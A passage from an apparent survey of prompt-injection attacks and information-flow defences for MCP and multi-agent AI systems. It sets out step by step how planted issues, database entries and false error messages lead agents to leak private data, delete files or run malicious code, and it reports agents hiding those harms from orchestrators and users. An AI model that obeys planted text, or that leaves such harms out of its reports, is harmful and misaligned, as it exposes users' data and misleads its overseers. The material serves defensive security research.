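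The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, breaks this kind of attack into four tool calls:

1. `list_issues` returns the public repository's issues, including the planted one.
2. `list_repositories` returns every repository the user's key can reach.
3. `get_file_contents` reads the README, or introductory file, of each repository, including the private ones.
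4. `create_or_update_file` writes what the agent found into the public repository.

In Invariant's demonstration, the agent opened a public pull request that revealed the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and information about the private repositories.

Every call was within the permissions the user had granted. The key could read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the user had asked for work on the public issues. Invariant Labs therefore says the server's code has no flaw for GitHub to patch. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call, but many users choose "Always Allow". Users who review each call would have to notice the private details in the last one, after approving several that looked routine.

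### Narrower tokens, sessions and outputs

One response to the attack is that a user should expect an agent to do anything its credential permits. A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* made this argument and pointed out that GitHub offers access tokens limited to a single repository. Such a token would have stopped the attack, as would several other restrictions, but each also prevents some ordinary work:

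| Restriction | What the attacker could no longer do | A legitimate task it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the public repository only | Reach the private files | Fixing public code with the help of a private design document |
| One repository per session | Reach the private files | Making the same change in several repositories |
| No public writes | Publish the data | Replying to a bug report in the public project |
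| Only issues from people who can change the code | Get the instructions to the agent | Handling bug reports from outside users |

GitHub (2026) recommends granting a token only the permissions it needs and using separate tokens for different projects. This is good advice for someone who maintains one project, but someone who moves between ten repositories has to keep switching tokens or create one that covers them all, which makes the attack possible again.

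Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid and proposes limiting each session to one repository. Its product enforces this by comparing the repository named in each tool call with those named earlier. The user can work on any repository without a new token, but has to start a new session for each. A search across all repositories doesn't specify one repository, so the rule would need a separate case for it.

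The rule also relies on everything in a public repository being public, which isn't true. A public repository can have unpublished security advisories that describe unfixed flaws, and alerts that contain leaked passwords. If the user's token and tools give the agent access to these, a planted issue could make the agent post them in a comment without leaving the repository.

GitHub's server has a read-only mode that removes all its writing tools. This would have prevented the pull request, but the user would have to post every reply and fix by hand. The mode also applies only to GitHub's server, so the agent could still leak data through a web-fetching tool from another server. Users can instead enable only selected tools, which is less restrictive, but the tool that opens pull requests works on both public and private repositories. GitHub's example of a selection contains tools for reading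 files, reading issues and opening pull requests, which together cover every stage of the attack.

GitHub has also added filters to the server. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would block tool calls to public repositories if they contained a recognised secret, such as an access token. This protects credentials but would not catch a salary or a plan to move abroad, which look like ordinary text. That December, GitHub (2025) introduced a "Lockdown mode" that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called an earlier proposal of this kind "interesting but crude", because it would also hide many useful contributions.

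### Labels from the server to the agent

In June 2026 Microsoft described a prototype, built with GitHub, that uses information-flow control against the same attack. A user can set GitHub's server to add labels to tool results. If the user also starts Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, with the experimental setting `FIDES_IFC`, the agent uses those labels to maintain a context label.

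In Microsoft's version of the attack, Sofia plants an issue in a public repository and Alex's agent handles it. Alex can also read a private repository, `contoso/core`. The labels change as follows:

| Step | Label on the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads Sofia's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
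| The agent reads a file in `contoso/core` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |

The model now makes a tool call to post a public comment containing text from the file. Copilot CLI attaches the context label to the call and checks the labeled call against a policy that forbids public posts from an untrusted, private context. Copilot CLI then shows Alex a dialog instead of posting the comment. The check works even if the model has rewritten the private text, because it depends on what the model has read, not on how the comment is worded.

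The labels go in `_meta`, the Model Context Protocol's field for extra information. Ordinary software reads and updates this field, so an instruction in an issue can't change the label. A label can cover a whole call or a single argument, such as the body of a message. Older clients can ignore the field and keep working, but without protection.

Servers can also use `_meta` to publish a policy for each tool. For servers that don't support labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them. Someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it and choose or write a policy, which is a lot of work for a server with dozens of tools.

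The prototype is less restrictive than the rule of one repository per session. Alex's agent can work across several private repositories without interruption. Under the policy Microsoft describes, it could also read Sofia's issue and then fix private code, since nothing would become public. But the prototype is still subject to label creep. If the agent reads a private design document while working on public code, every later public comment in the session needs approval, even one that only thanks Sofia for her report. Alex can at least approve the comment without starting again with a different token.

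Ntousakis's gateway, SAMOS, stops the attack one step earlier by labeling tools rather than individual pieces of data. After the agent has read a public issue, SAMOS blocks it from reading a private repository, so the private text never reaches the model. The thesis says this preserves the original functionality. That is true when the agent works only on public issues, but the rule also prevents it from using a public bug report to fix private code. The rule is closer to a capability restriction that depends on the session's history than to a check on where private data goes. Because the same GitHub tool reads both kinds of repository, developers would also have to split it in two or make it report which kind it had read.

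### Asking before data reaches someone new

A "private" label is enough to keep data off a public page, but messages between colleagues need labels that list the permitted readers. In Microsoft's mail example, the agent could not send Marco a reply based on Priya's sales preview without asking, because only Alex was allowed to read both emails. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply's label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent it without asking.

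Restricting the agent's capabilities would not help much with this kind of mistake. The agent needs to read Priya's messages and write to Marco to handle Alex's mail, and the mistake is only in combining the two.

Microsoft's policy for posting in Teams, its workplace chat service, uses the same lists. Before the agent posts, the policy software looks up the channel's members and compares them with the people allowed to read the message. It then applies these rules in order:

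1. If the context is trusted, post the message.
2. If every member is allowed to read it, post the message.
3. Otherwise, ask the user and identify the members who would newly gain access.

Suppose an agent has read an outsider's message and drafted a post that only Alex and Priya may read, for a channel that also includes Marco. The outsider's message makes the context untrusted, so the policy requires Alex's approval before the agent can share the post with Marco. This makes declassification robust, because the agent can share information with someone new without approval only if no untrusted text has influenced its context. An attacker could still make the agent request approval, and a careless user might grant it.

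The first rule, like FIDES's permissive rule, doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes. If Alex's agent had read only trusted company data, it could post the sales figures in a channel that includes Marco without asking.

Agents do make such mistakes. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. The developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots of their changes for review, and the agents had posted them publicly. A developer's own screenshots would normally count as trusted, so a policy that blocks posts only when the agent's context is both untrusted and private could let them through. A policy that checks who is allowed to read the data in every public post would stop them if the screenshots had been labelled private.

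### Labels that are wrong, broad or missing

According to Microsoft's summary, GitHub's server labels both files and issues from private repositories as trusted. But under the label rules on pkg.go.dev, which documents the server's code, issues are always untrusted because anyone who can write one could plant instructions. Files in private repositories are trusted because only collaborators can add them, while files in public repositories are untrusted because outsiders can contribute through pull requests. The rules also treat some data in public repositories as private, including draft releases, unpublished security advisories and security alerts. A session confined to one public repository could therefore still trigger the check if the agent read any of this data and tried to publish it.

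Trusting private files is risky because collaborators often add text that outsiders wrote. A company might copy an open-source library into its private repository, or save a customer's email as a test case. If that text contained planted instructions, an agent could read them and its context would still be labeled trusted, so the policy that stopped Sofia's attack would not apply.

An agent could also accidentally turn untrusted text into trusted text. After reading a hostile public issue, it might use its user's credentials to write the attacker's instructions into a private file. The server would label that file as trusted in a later session. Preventing this requires a separate integrity policy on writes to private repositories, or a person who reviews each change before it is made.

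GitHub's server gives each result a single label, so if a search returns one private issue and twenty public ones, the whole result is labelled private. This is the safe choice once all the issues are in the same context, because the model could copy text from any of them, but it speeds up label creep. The label also doesn't list who can read a private repository. The client has to look that up before it sends anything, since two private repositories may belong to different teams.

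*Add ifc label for issue_read tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), a change to the server's code, leaves out the label when the server can't find out whether a repository is private. This is meant to avoid wrong labels, but a client that treats unlabelled data as public would still get private repositories wrong. Labelling the result as untrusted and private would be safer, though it would cause some unnecessary prompts.

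Copilot CLI also had policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools when Microsoft described it, and it did not support labels from other MCP servers. An agent connected to a second server could therefore still send the private file through that server.

### What GitHub and Microsoft have released

Microsoft's Agent Framework, for developers who build their own agents, includes label checks against both data theft and sabotage. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts incoming issues, and a planted issue contains an instruction to post `.env`, a file that often contains passwords. The framework lets the agent read the file but then blocks the public comment, because the agent's context has become private. It also stops the agent from changing files while its context is untrusted.

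The example shows why labels need to be accurate. The agent has a file-reading tool so that it can quote relevant code in its replies. Because the tool labels every file as private, quoting even one line of a public project's code would need approval. Labels based on each repository's visibility, as on GitHub's server, would avoid this.

Microsoft's documentation still describes the feature as experimental and available only in Python. Developers can choose whether a violation blocks the call or asks the user. They can also turn enforcement off and log what it would have blocked, which lets them estimate how often it would interrupt users.

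Sandboxing has progressed faster. On 7 October 2026 GitHub (2026) made local sandboxes, which restrict access to files, the network and Git credentials, generally available in Copilot CLI. Organisations can require them. A sandbox that kept the private repository's credentials from the agent would have stopped Invariant's attack. Network restrictions that allowed connections to GitHub would not have been enough, because the private text came from GitHub and went back there.

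GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically when something happens in a repository, had the same weakness a year after Invariant's report. Levi's *GitLost* (July 2026) describes an attack by the security firm Noma on a workflow that could read an organisation's other repositories and comment on public issues. Noma planted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. When an automation assigned the issue, the agent copied a private README into a public comment. GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this, but Levi got past them by adding the word "Additionally" to the request.

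Agentic Workflows already used integrity labels to stop agents from seeing content written by insufficiently trusted authors. By default, GitHub now hides outsiders' issues from agents in public repositories, but maintainers who want an agent to sort those issues have to relax the setting. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledged that the system tracked private data but did not control where it went, and so "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

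Software can stop an agent from posting a public comment after it has read a private repository. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported Noma's view that code could not fix the flaw, which may be true of the prompt injection itself, since no patch can make a model reliably ignore planted text. On 12 July, six days after Noma published the attack, GitHub merged a change to its default limits on flows from private to public places. GitHub's *feat* (2026) lets developers disable the limits completely or exempt particular servers. A team that publishes release notes from a private repository may need an exemption, but disabling the limits completely would also leave its other private data exposed.

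## Tests of whether labels follow influence through a language model

The safe default is to give a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read, as Costa and colleagues do in FIDES. Because this causes label creep, several research groups have tried to find out which inputs affected an output.

Tracking influence through a language model is difficult because the influence may leave no matching words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a research agent that paraphrases a confidential patient note and puts the diagnosis in a memo. In a second case, a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a tool that sends data out instead of the one that runs code. In a third, the agent saves a secret revenue forecast to its memory and uses the figure in a report days later, in a new session.

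### Keeping only the labels that mattered

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Suppose an agent has a private contract and a public manual in its context, and the user asks a question that the manual answers. Under the safe default, the answer is labeled private. Costa and colleagues describe the permissive method as looking for a smaller set of inputs that yields a comparable answer, then generating the answer again from that set alone. If the manual is enough, the answer is labeled public and the agent can post it.

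Siddiqui and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in an agent setting, the method gave a more permissive label in over 85% of cases than a baseline that relied on the model's own prediction of the label. That figure doesn't show how often the more permissive label was correct. Generating the answer again without the contract helps with correctness, since the model can't copy from a contract that is no longer in its input. But the answer could still reveal something about the contract if the contract's contents affected which inputs the method kept.

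Any token in a model's input may weakly affect any later token, so *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much information flows instead. It estimates how much an observer of the output could learn about a given part of the input, and a policy intervenes only if that amount is large enough.

### Why a weak signal doesn't prove that an input was harmless

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved that measurements of this kind can miss an input that decides the answer. Suppose a document contains a value *u*, which is 1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject", and the model's log-odds of answering "approve" are 20*u*. When *u* is 1, the model approves with a probability *p* that is almost exactly 1. The rate at which log *p* changes with *u* is

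20 × (1 − *p*) ≈ 0.00000004

Changing *u* to −1 reverses the answer, yet by this measure the document hardly matters. GIF's measure also shrinks when the model is confident. Deleting an input to see whether the output changes has a different weakness. If the same secret appears twice, deleting one copy does not change the output.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model moves information between positions in a text. To a first approximation, an input can affect the output only if later positions attend to it. But a model can also attend strongly to text it doesn't use, so Sightline records how much each part of the model attends to each input, and a classifier trained on labelled examples estimates whether that input affected the output.

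A decisive input can also receive little attention, so Xu and colleagues statistically limit the chance of missing a true flow. With 1,000 groups of related code repositories, they would draw one input that truly affected an output from each group, score all 1,000 inputs, and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new program resembles those in the sample, Sightline then has at most a 10/1,001 chance, or about 1%, of missing a true flow.

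Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on model calls from 2,103 groups of open-source repositories, using four models. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so the safe default of assuming that every input affects the output was right about most of them. Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels, missed about 1% of true flows, and took 0.12–0.20 seconds per call. The researchers reconstructed the inputs from the code because they couldn't run each application with its real users and accounts.

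A smaller test on AgentDojo with a Qwen3-8B agent allowed a 5% miss rate. Sightline removed half the label creep, and an integrity policy that used its labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 calls, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

The 1% is also an average over ordinary programs, so the miss rate could be higher on inputs chosen by an attacker. AgentDojo's attacks were written to hijack agents, not to evade Sightline. Even an attacker who didn't know how to evade it could try many times. If misses were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 hostile emails lost its label would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

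Sightline also misses more flows when the model is confident, which matters because confident outputs include short decisions, and an agent may act on a single "yes". When Xu and colleagues set Sightline to miss 5% of flows overall on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident. Setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence corrects this with little loss, as Sightline still removed 42.5–61.0% of the unnecessary labels.

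### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint searches an agent's logs for information flows after the agent has finished. It first compares data from untrusted sources with the arguments of later tool calls, looking for copied text and then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the untrusted text had been replaced with something neutral. It also saves labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can link a later session to the original source.

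In April 2026 Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and half don't. They compared it with a baseline they call FIDES:

| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies all or part of the source text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
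| Agent rewrites the text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Source affects only which action the agent takes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other true flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but the output shares the source's topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, all other cases | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The baseline's figures were 54.0% and 50.5%. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, and the baseline's was 0.522.

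NeuroTaint's low number of false alarms depends on the benchmark's mix of scenarios. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output shared only a topic with the untrusted source, and its precision would have been much lower if the benchmark had included more of them. Research agents constantly produce such output, because they read web pages about a subject and then write about it.

The baseline's results are a poor guide to FIDES itself. A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, above the baseline's 0.522. FIDES comes close to such a program within a single session, because it labels any call the model makes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, whatever the wording. It should therefore not miss 15 of the 60 scenarios in which the agent copied text, as the baseline did. The baseline also raised no alarms in the 80 scenarios from four of the frameworks,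 which looks like a fault in how Cai and colleagues connected it.

They also argue that FIDES can't detect hostile text that changes only the agent's choice of tool. But FIDES's trusted-action policy would block the call that sends data out, because the model has read the poisoned search result.

In Costa and colleagues' formal model, data that a tool writes to a store gets a label, and anything the tool later reads from the store carries that label. For this to work in practice, a memory database has to save the label with the text, and many agents use databases that don't.

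NeuroTaint adds an average of 0.25 seconds per execution, and each question to the language model takes about 457 tokens. This overhead is small, but the audit comes too late to stop anything. A company could use it to learn which web page led its agent to email a customer list to a stranger, but only after the stranger had the list. An audit also needs a reliable log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported any protection against tampering with the record.

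### Requests that don't look like requests

In September 2026 Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, showed how an outsider can get private data from an agent without prompt injection. In their example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife, Emily, wants it. She uses one of three methods:

- **Shared work:** Emily creates a shared page and asks Jane to fill in her professional notes.
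- **Deletion:** Emily lists true and invented details about Mark and asks for help removing the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the details it leaves are the true ones.
- **Two channels:** Emily asks by email for a one-word reply, "completed", while a shared page asks for the full details.

The attacks mainly targeted a prompt that told the model to check identity and get consent whenever someone requested information. Earlier attacks had obtained 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items. Attacks using shared work obtained 52.2%, those using deletion 75.6%, and those using two channels 43.8%, although the paper elsewhere gives 38.5% for the last. The model often didn't recognise that anyone was requesting information, so it didn't check identity or ask for consent.

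Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares data, regardless of how the model interprets its task. Ordinary code checks whether the recipient may see the protected records. If the recipient may not, a separate model compares the records with the proposed output and classifies the output as "safe" or "blocked". FlowSeal reduced the three leak rates to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence and 44.7% for the defence described above. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack's leak rate was 34.7% under another defence and zero under FlowSeal.

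Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe". FlowSeal treats all protected records as already read when the agent starts, so the labels alone would block everything the agent writes to Emily. The labels guarantee that each message is checked, and the checking model decides whether it is sent. When the researchers replaced that model with a checker that always blocked, the agent completed no harmless tasks. With one that always approved, 24.9% of the sensitive items were obtained through shared work.

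The experiments also exclude prompt injection, so they don't show whether an attacker could get the agent to write text that misleads the checker. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might split one fact across several messages, each of which looks safe on its own. FlowSeal was also overcautious. When the person concerned was willing to consent, it shared the requested records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61–87% for the other defences, mostly because the agent asked for consent less often.

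### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

Shim and colleagues write that "all policy enforcement of FIDES are performed by the LLM backend" and conclude that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks. They didn't test FIDES, partly because they couldn't connect it to their benchmark.

Costa and colleagues' paper contradicts this description, because ordinary code checks the calls and aborts if one fails the check. The model influences which data it opens and which calls it proposes, but it can't skip the check by misunderstanding Emily's request. FIDES and FlowSeal work the same way in this respect, and FIDES doesn't ask a second model to approve exceptions.

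Whether FIDES would stop the attacks depends on its configuration. Mark's diagnosis would have a label that excludes Emily, so a rule requiring permitted flow would block the agent from writing it on her page. Under the permissive rule, FIDES would still block the call if Emily's message arrived as an email, because it would treat the email as untrusted. It would allow the call if the designer passed her message to the agent as the user's request, because it would then treat the message as trusted.

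The deletion attack is harder to anticipate. A designer could easily classify deleting a line as changing a document rather than sending data, and then no confidentiality check would run. To catch the leak, the policy has to treat every edit to a shared page as a message to everyone who can see the page.

### What a guarantee rests on

Label tracking requires a complete list of such sinks. It also requires data to have the right label when it enters, since no method of passing labels through a model can correct a wrong one. FlowSeal protects only records that someone has registered or that software has identified from contacts and access lists. If an email about Mark's diagnosis is not among those records, FlowSeal has nothing to compare with the agent's output and lets the output through.

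Like GitHub's trusted label on private files, a label based on an email's sender can be wrong when someone passes on a stranger's text. If Carla forwards a stranger's email to Ana, the sender is Carla, but the stranger wrote the instructions inside. Costa and colleagues describe a finer integrity label that lists everyone who could have written the data. Combining two pieces of data combines their lists, so the label on a summary of Carla's report and the stranger's email would name both people. But this works only if the software that first labels the forwarded email detects the quoted text.

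The rule for passing labels through the model also has to be sound. Giving the output every label in the input is sound, provided that the software counts all the input, including text from memory. Permissive propagation and Sightline are less certain to be sound, but they impose fewer restrictions. A designer could use the strict labels for payments, public posts and other actions that nobody can undo, and Sightline's looser ones where a mistake is easy to reverse.

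## OMNI-LEAK, an attack that crosses an orchestrator and its sub-agents

A company can divide an agent's work so that one part reads private data, another sends messages, and neither can do both. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system and found that a single planted database entry could make the parts work together to leak the data.

The system had an orchestrator and two sub-agents. The orchestrator split the user's request into parts and delegated them to the sub-agents. The database agent turned questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the notification agent wrote and sent emails. Neither sub-agent had any information about the other, and all communication between them went through the orchestrator.

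The database had a public table, which included employees' departments, and a private table, which included their Social Security numbers. The database agent had only the current user's access. If that user had no right to the private table, the agent could not read it or detect that it existed. An attacker without access therefore could not get the numbers by asking for them, whatever the wording of the request.

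### From a department name to an email

The attacker only has to get text into the public table. Naik and colleagues suggest that this could be a junior employee who can add records, or a customer whose complaint the company's software files automatically. The attack then takes five steps:

1. The attacker writes instructions into a field meant for a department's name.
2. A user with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. While looking up the answer, the database agent reads the planted entry.
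3. The database agent follows the instructions and retrieves the Social Security numbers.
4. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to send them to the attacker's address, and the orchestrator passes this on to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent emails the numbers to the attacker.

The access control worked as designed, because the user in step 2 was allowed to read the private table. But it checked only whose session the agent was working in, not whose instructions the agent was following.

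### How often the attack worked

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, which presented the leak as a step the agent had to complete first, a compliance rule or a required output format. Each attack had one version for an attacker who knew how the database was organised and one for an attacker who didn't. They tested each version with five harmless questions and three database sizes, from 5 to 100 rows per table, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the correct address.

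The table shows how many questions a privileged user would ask, on average, for each successful attack. The ranges cover the three database sizes:

| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One success in 1,500 runs | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

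Another table in the paper gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't change the overall conclusion. Hiding the database layout made the attacks less frequent but did not stop them, and database size had no consistent effect.

Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of 1 in 500 could expose a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that all 100 people can read the private table and that each asks one question a day that touches the planted entry. In most companies far fewer people would have that access, so the leak would take longer. A user might also have noticed the attack, because it reduced the share of questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly from 92–100% to 62–78%.

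All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist these particular attacks better. In a public competition with 13 models, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. The competition did not test multi-agent systems, but *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026) tested one with six agents. Injections succeeded 43% of the time through tool outputs, 31% through messages between agents and 28% through manipulation of the orchestrator. Manipulating the orchestrator did the most damage per success because it turned one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system.

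### A weaker sub-agent can hide the attack from a stronger orchestrator

Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised the planted entry as suspicious, but using it only as the orchestrator left the system vulnerable. When Naik and colleagues paired it with sub-agents running GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper model, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. When they swapped the two models, it succeeded at most once in 84 questions, and never in four of the six settings.

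GPT-4.1 mini read the planted text and paraphrased its instructions in a way that obscured their purpose. The orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4, received only this paraphrase, which looked like an ordinary request from another agent. The system's security depended mainly on the model that read the untrusted data first, and companies would often choose that model for its low price.

This result also weakens the paper's recommendation to put a monitor on every message between agents. A monitor between the database agent and the orchestrator would receive the same paraphrase that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted. A monitor that inspected the database entry before any model rewrote it would do better, though it could still miss an attack with unfamiliar wording.

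In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a newer orchestrator, Minimax-M3, failed to notice harm that its sub-agents had done. The user wanted a summary of a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent summarised the page and deleted the file. A second, assigned to verify the first one's work, confirmed the summary and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both replies and gave the user the summary without mentioning the missing file. The case shows that a second agent is a poor check if it reads the same hostile page, though a single run can't show how often such failures happen.

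### False reports that redirect the orchestrator

An orchestrator uses its sub-agents' replies to decide what to do next, so an attacker can redirect it with a false status report. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this on three multi-agent frameworks. In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file that contains a fake error message stating that the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

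Attacks from a web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and orchestrator. (A simple mean of the paper's figures for each model gives roughly 49% to 77%.) Older prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but ran it in 58–90% of the runs with the false error. Testing whether a model refuses a harmful request would therefore have been a poor guide to how the system built from it behaves. These rates are out of date because the models are from 2024, but orchestrators still have to act on error reports to be useful.

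In several runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it. It then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator told it to run the code. The warnings served as an integrity label, but nothing in the system ensured that they reached the orchestrator with the result.

### Why checking each agent separately misses the leak

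Suppose a security team reviews the agents in OMNI-LEAK one at a time against the lethal trifecta, and assumes that the database agent can only read:

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Yes, for privileged users | Yes | No |
| Notification agent | No access of its own | No access of its own | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Only through the database agent | Only through the database agent | Only through the notification agent |

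The database agent has two of the three properties and the notification agent has one, so each would pass the review. The whole system has all three, however, because the orchestrator connects the two agents. The orchestrator itself looks the safest of all, since its only tools are these sub-agents. The review has to treat a message from one agent to another as a path for data, and count whatever an agent can get the others to do as one of its own capabilities.

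*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes the same problem with tools from different MCP servers, where each call looks valid on its own and the harm shows only in the full sequence. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), three workers each receive part of a 16-field incident record and pass their checks, but the agent that collects their work can reconstruct the record. In the paper's controlled comparison, local checks let a forbidden disclosure through in 413 of 480 trials, while a global check let none through. Each approach delivered the permitted information in 459 of 480 trials.

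ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist product had this weakness. The security firm AppOmni found that Now Assist agents could recruit one another by default if an administrator had deployed them to the same chat channel. AppOmni's researcher created a ticket from an account that could not read other people's tickets. When an administrator asked a harmless ticket-sorting agent to process it, instructions in the ticket made that agent recruit a more powerful one, which copied a restricted ticket's contents into the researcher's ticket. The agents ran with the administrator's access, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

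ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. The researcher called this alarming because it wasn't a bug (The Hacker News, 2025). Two of AppOmni's main recommendations are to have a person approve powerful actions and to put agents that don't need to work together in separate teams. Neither requires a monitoring product like the one AppOmni sells.

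### The database agent could also write

The table above is based on a database agent that could only read, but in the experiment it could also write. Naik and colleagues ran a variant without the notification agent, in which the planted text was an instruction for the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table. This worked on every model, including Claude Sonnet 4, which leaked the numbers about once in every 9 to 15 questions when the attacker knew the database layout.

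The database agent therefore had the whole trifecta by itself, since it could read private data, read the attacker's text and write where the attacker could look. A reviewer examining only that agent would have found this by testing what its query tool could do. The email attack would still work if the database agent were read-only, because the agent only has to retrieve the numbers.

Claude Sonnet 4's different results on the two sets of attacks also show how narrow a model's resistance can be. The attacks used nearly the same wording, but one set asked for an email and the other for a change to the database. Naik and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that Anthropic had trained the model to recognise phishing, which a suspicious address often signals.

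Naik and colleagues built the database agent with LangChain, a popular toolkit. LangChain's sample instructions for these agents tell the model not to insert, update or delete anything, but the instructions printed in the OMNI-LEAK paper have no such line. Adding it might have helped, but a planted entry could still make the model ignore it. LangChain also advises developers to give the database connection as few permissions as possible, a restriction that applies even if the model ignores its instructions.

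A read-only rule is less reliable when it is enforced by software between the model and the database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports a way around the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference server for Postgres, which the company had already retired. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a worse flaw in Amazon's Postgres server for agents, where a crafted statement could get past the read-only check and run commands on the database's host machine. In a related bulletin, AWS (2026) recommends connecting through a database account with minimal privileges, so that the database itself refuses any forbidden statement that reaches it.

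Supabase, a database company, does this in its server's read-only mode, which runs every query as a read-only database user. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by the firm General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding agent to list support tickets. A ticket planted by an attacker makes the agent read private tables and write their contents where the attacker can see them. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), no customer has reported such a leak. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, and advises developers to connect agents only to test data.

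### What agents tell each other without an attacker

Agents also share more private data than necessary when nobody is attacking them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that sent the user an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private data, but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record.

The test used 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, with five older models and a coordinator with one worker. Each scenario typically had 29 private fields, of which the task needed three. A run counted as a leak if any other private field appeared. Final answers leaked in 27.2% of runs, and internal messages leaked in 68.8%. The internal rate was 69.3% in scenarios without an attack, so most of the internal leakage was ordinary oversharing.

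Checking only final answers would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak. The paper's summary gives the figure as 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is a share of all runs, and only 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere. A "leak" here often means only that one trusted agent passed too much data to another. Nobody outside has the data yet, and El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from a breach. In a system like the one OMNI-LEAK attacks, however, the agent that receives the excess data may be able to send email.

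Filters on final answers had no effect on internal messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore built an interceptor that removes private fields from messages between agents unless the recipient's task needs them. In a test of 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A similar filter could have stopped OMNI-LEAK, because a notification agent has no reason to receive Social Security numbers. But someone has to specify in advance which fields each task needs, and the filter has to recognise the data even after an agent has rephrased it.

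### Limiting recipients and separating sessions

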